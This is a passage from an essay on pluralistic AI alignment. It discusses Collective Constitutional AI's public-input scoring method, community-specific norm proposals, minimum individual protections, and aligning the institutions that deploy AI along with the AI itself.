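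*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that all three kinds of pluralism say too little about how society organises and contests values. In a list of views, the pastor's opinion and a stranger's look alike, though the pastor may be able to have the girl's family shunned. It adds that developers should not show, count or act on every preference people express. The three kinds of pluralism therefore help developers present a disagreement, but somebody still has to decide which views to include, which perspectives users may choose and which population to copy.

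### Letting the public write the principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the best-known attempt to give the public some of these decisions. Researchers from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The sample was representative in age, gender, income and region, but it excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or unintelligible, which left 275.

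Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. The researchers chose that cut-off because it gave the public's constitution as many distinct ideas as the one Anthropic was then using. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

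Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model with the public constitution, which was based on principles the public agreed on, showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. However, its answers to opinion polls were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often.

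The experiment shows that a company can train a working model on public input, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed the principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

According to the LessWrong essay, looking for common ground discards what minorities care about most. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But the scoring formula is stricter than majority rule. It lets a minority block principles it dislikes, but not obtain principles that only it cares strongly about. Suppose group A has twice as many members as group B, and that 95 per cent of A and 70 per cent of B agree with a statement. About 87 per cent of all participants support the statement, but it scores only 0.665, so it fails. If instead 95 per cent of B want some protection and 60 per cent of A agree, the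 score is 0.57, so that fails too.

The statements that Huang and colleagues left out support the objection. One said that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups. The researchers had also started the process with some example statements, including one that AI should "prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", but nothing like that is in the final constitution. The final constitution does include the principle about disabled people, which had no close match in Anthropic's constitution. The process can therefore keep a minority's concern when the majority shares it, but it loses concerns that the majority opposes or doesn't understand.

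*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that the method gives no formal guarantees and suggests borrowing from multi-winner voting, the theory of how to elect committees. Some committee rules guarantee seats to any large enough group that agrees on its candidates. A third of the participants, if they agreed, could then secure about 25 of the 75 principles. This would give minorities a say, but the constitution could include one principle that puts the common good first and another that puts liberty first, and the model would have to resolve the conflict.

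An alternative is to settle the conflict for now and keep a record of it. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) calls this provisional consensus. The people in charge make a decision, give public reasons, record who dissented and set out how others can get it revised. For the two statements about liberty and the common good, they would publish the votes, explain what the model will do when the statements conflict, and specify a date or a kind of complaint that would reopen the matter. The decision would still go against the losing side, but that side would know what to challenge.

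Companies have so far treated such exercises mostly as experiments. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, finds clear evidence that the major developers have explored democratic methods, but concludes that nobody seems to have adopted them meaningfully.

### A patchwork of local norms

If no single list of principles can satisfy everyone, each community could have its own. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. The title's image comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt rather than to seeing some deep truth more clearly.

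They think much work on alignment assumes an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on one ethics. Their main example is Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what humanity would want if it knew more. They compare the axiom to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They drop the convergence axiom and treat disagreement as permanent. In their view, diverse societies hold together through courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise, which people can follow without sharing values.

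Leibo and colleagues therefore want AI to behave *appropriately*, meaning in line with the norms of the setting it is in. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from an assistant that helps write comedy but not from one that provides technical support. A single system that has to serve every setting will suit the least forgiving one, which they think is why chatbots sound bland. They propose four principles:

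- AI systems should know more about the situation they are in.
- Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use.
- Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
- Authority should be spread among users, app developers, platforms and regulators, with none of them in complete control.

Leibo and colleagues argue that people using only the vocabulary of their own culture can't tell which of their rules others would also accept, or which are vital to cooperation and which are merely "silly", because children learn universal and local moral rules together and adults punish violations of both in the same way. They infer this partly from research showing that people rely on inherited practical knowledge without understanding why it works. Their argument supports Walzer's warning that principles meant to be neutral may still use the language of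 a local morality.

Leibo and colleagues also posted the essay on LessWrong, where one reader objected that Yudkowsky's AI would act only where people's wishes already agree, and so would not impose agreement on anyone. A co-author replied that somebody has to measure that agreement, and will do so using the assumptions of a particular culture. To people elsewhere, the result could look the same as imposing agreement.

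This is a good reason for developers to be modest, but it proves less than it may seem to. People who can't identify universal rules from inside their culture can still compare it with others. Walzer, on whom Leibo and colleagues draw, recognised at once what the marchers in Prague meant by "Truth" and "Justice". The claim also applies to communities. If nobody can tell from inside which rules are vital, the elders of the girl's church can't tell whether their rule about chastity is one of them.

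### When the local norm is the problem

Suppose the girl's school belongs to her church and gives every pupil a chatbot. Most parents sincerely believe that a family has a right to know when a daughter is pregnant, so the school has the chatbot report any pupil who mentions a pregnancy. This rule would expose the girl to her father, who threw her sister out of the house.

Gabriel argues that not every such rule should be accepted. Unless one adopts a naive relativism, governing a territory doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide how people use AI there, and some technologies may need built-in limits even where an oppressive practice is popular. He adds that, in practice, decent local moralities also conflict with one another, and an AI system that works worldwide may be hard to divide into local versions.

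It is also unclear whose norm the rule is. The parents supported it, but the girl had no vote. As with the objectionable concepts discussed earlier, some members of a community may fully understand its rules and have good reason to reject them. The girl also belongs to several communities, including a family, a church, a country and perhaps an online forum for pregnant teenagers. Leibo and colleagues would spread authority among several bodies with defined roles, but the girl's safety depends on which body prevails when they disagree.

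They would have communities act within broader social limits, while the company that provides the underlying model keeps basic safety rules in place. They also accept widely held condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, but treat them as practical principles that protect coexistence rather than as timeless truths. They call this pragmatism rather than relativism because its central aim is to keep conflicts from getting out of control.

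That aim is too weak to deal with oppression, because an oppressive community can be very stable. One of their own examples shows this: the federal enforcement of school desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. They use it to illustrate how people may obey a law they dislike because the state backs it with force. But the federal government was overriding a local norm and met fierce resistance, so somebody who cared only about avoiding conflict might have left the schools segregated. To explain why the government was right to act, we need a further principle, such as that Black children had a claim to equal treatment whatever their neighbours thought.

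The most plausible version of localism therefore includes a minimum set of individual protections that no community can remove. For the school's chatbot, these might be accurate medical information, help in an emergency, a clear warning before it passes on anything the girl says, and a way to reach a different adviser. Beyond these protections, the school could have the chatbot teach its religion and explain why the church opposes abortion. Communities will also disagree about which protections to include. The parents may regard secrecy as an attack on the family, and some people would want the list to protect access to abortion while others would want it to protect the life of the fetus. But a short list of protections leaves fewer people living under rules they reject than a full moral code does, and it lets someone in the girl's position seek help elsewhere.

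### Aligning the institutions as well

A good floor would achieve little if the organisation running the chatbot had reasons to ignore it. Edelman and colleagues argue that an AI perfectly aligned with its operator can still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. Developers and governments would therefore have to align institutions at the same time as AI, which is what "full-stack" means in the title of their essay. Suppose the girl's chatbot understands that she wants to feel less alone. A company that earns money from the time she spends talking could use that to keep her talking instead of helping her find a friend. A thicker model of her values would then make the chatbot better at exploiting her.

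Edelman and colleagues attribute such failures partly to distorted incentives and neglected shared goals. They add that correction is too slow, since regulation takes years or decades while products change much faster. They propose changing markets and regulators as well as AI, for example through economic mechanisms that reward what people find meaningful.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of delegation. An AI can go wrong because its objective is misstated, because the people in charge can't see what it is doing, or because it serves some people at the expense of others. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. In predictive policing, for example, biased arrest records may direct officers to neighbourhoods whose residents have the least power to correct the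 system. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, rather than simply whether it is aligned, and wants institutions in which affected communities can contest the answer.

Nelson (2026) argues in *Field Theory* that AI systems are opaque partly because they are complicated and partly because companies profit from keeping them opaque. If she is right, better tools for inspecting models won't be enough unless somebody can require companies to use them and publish the results.

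The argument for aligning institutions makes a strong case about what is wrong, but acting on it would be very difficult. A company can change a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon, but nobody knows how to redesign a market around what people find meaningful. Reformers would also have to decide which values the new institutions should serve, and people disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the girl. Still, an institution can at least debate the question in public and change its answer when it turns out to be wrong.

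Some smaller steps are possible without a new economic system. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* suggests that public bodies buying AI for use on contested social questions should require evidence that the affected communities helped to define the problem and test the result. Before the school bought its chatbot, it would have to show that pupils, as well as their parents, had discussed the reporting rule. A regulator could also require the chatbot to tell each pupil who wrote its rules and where to complain about them.
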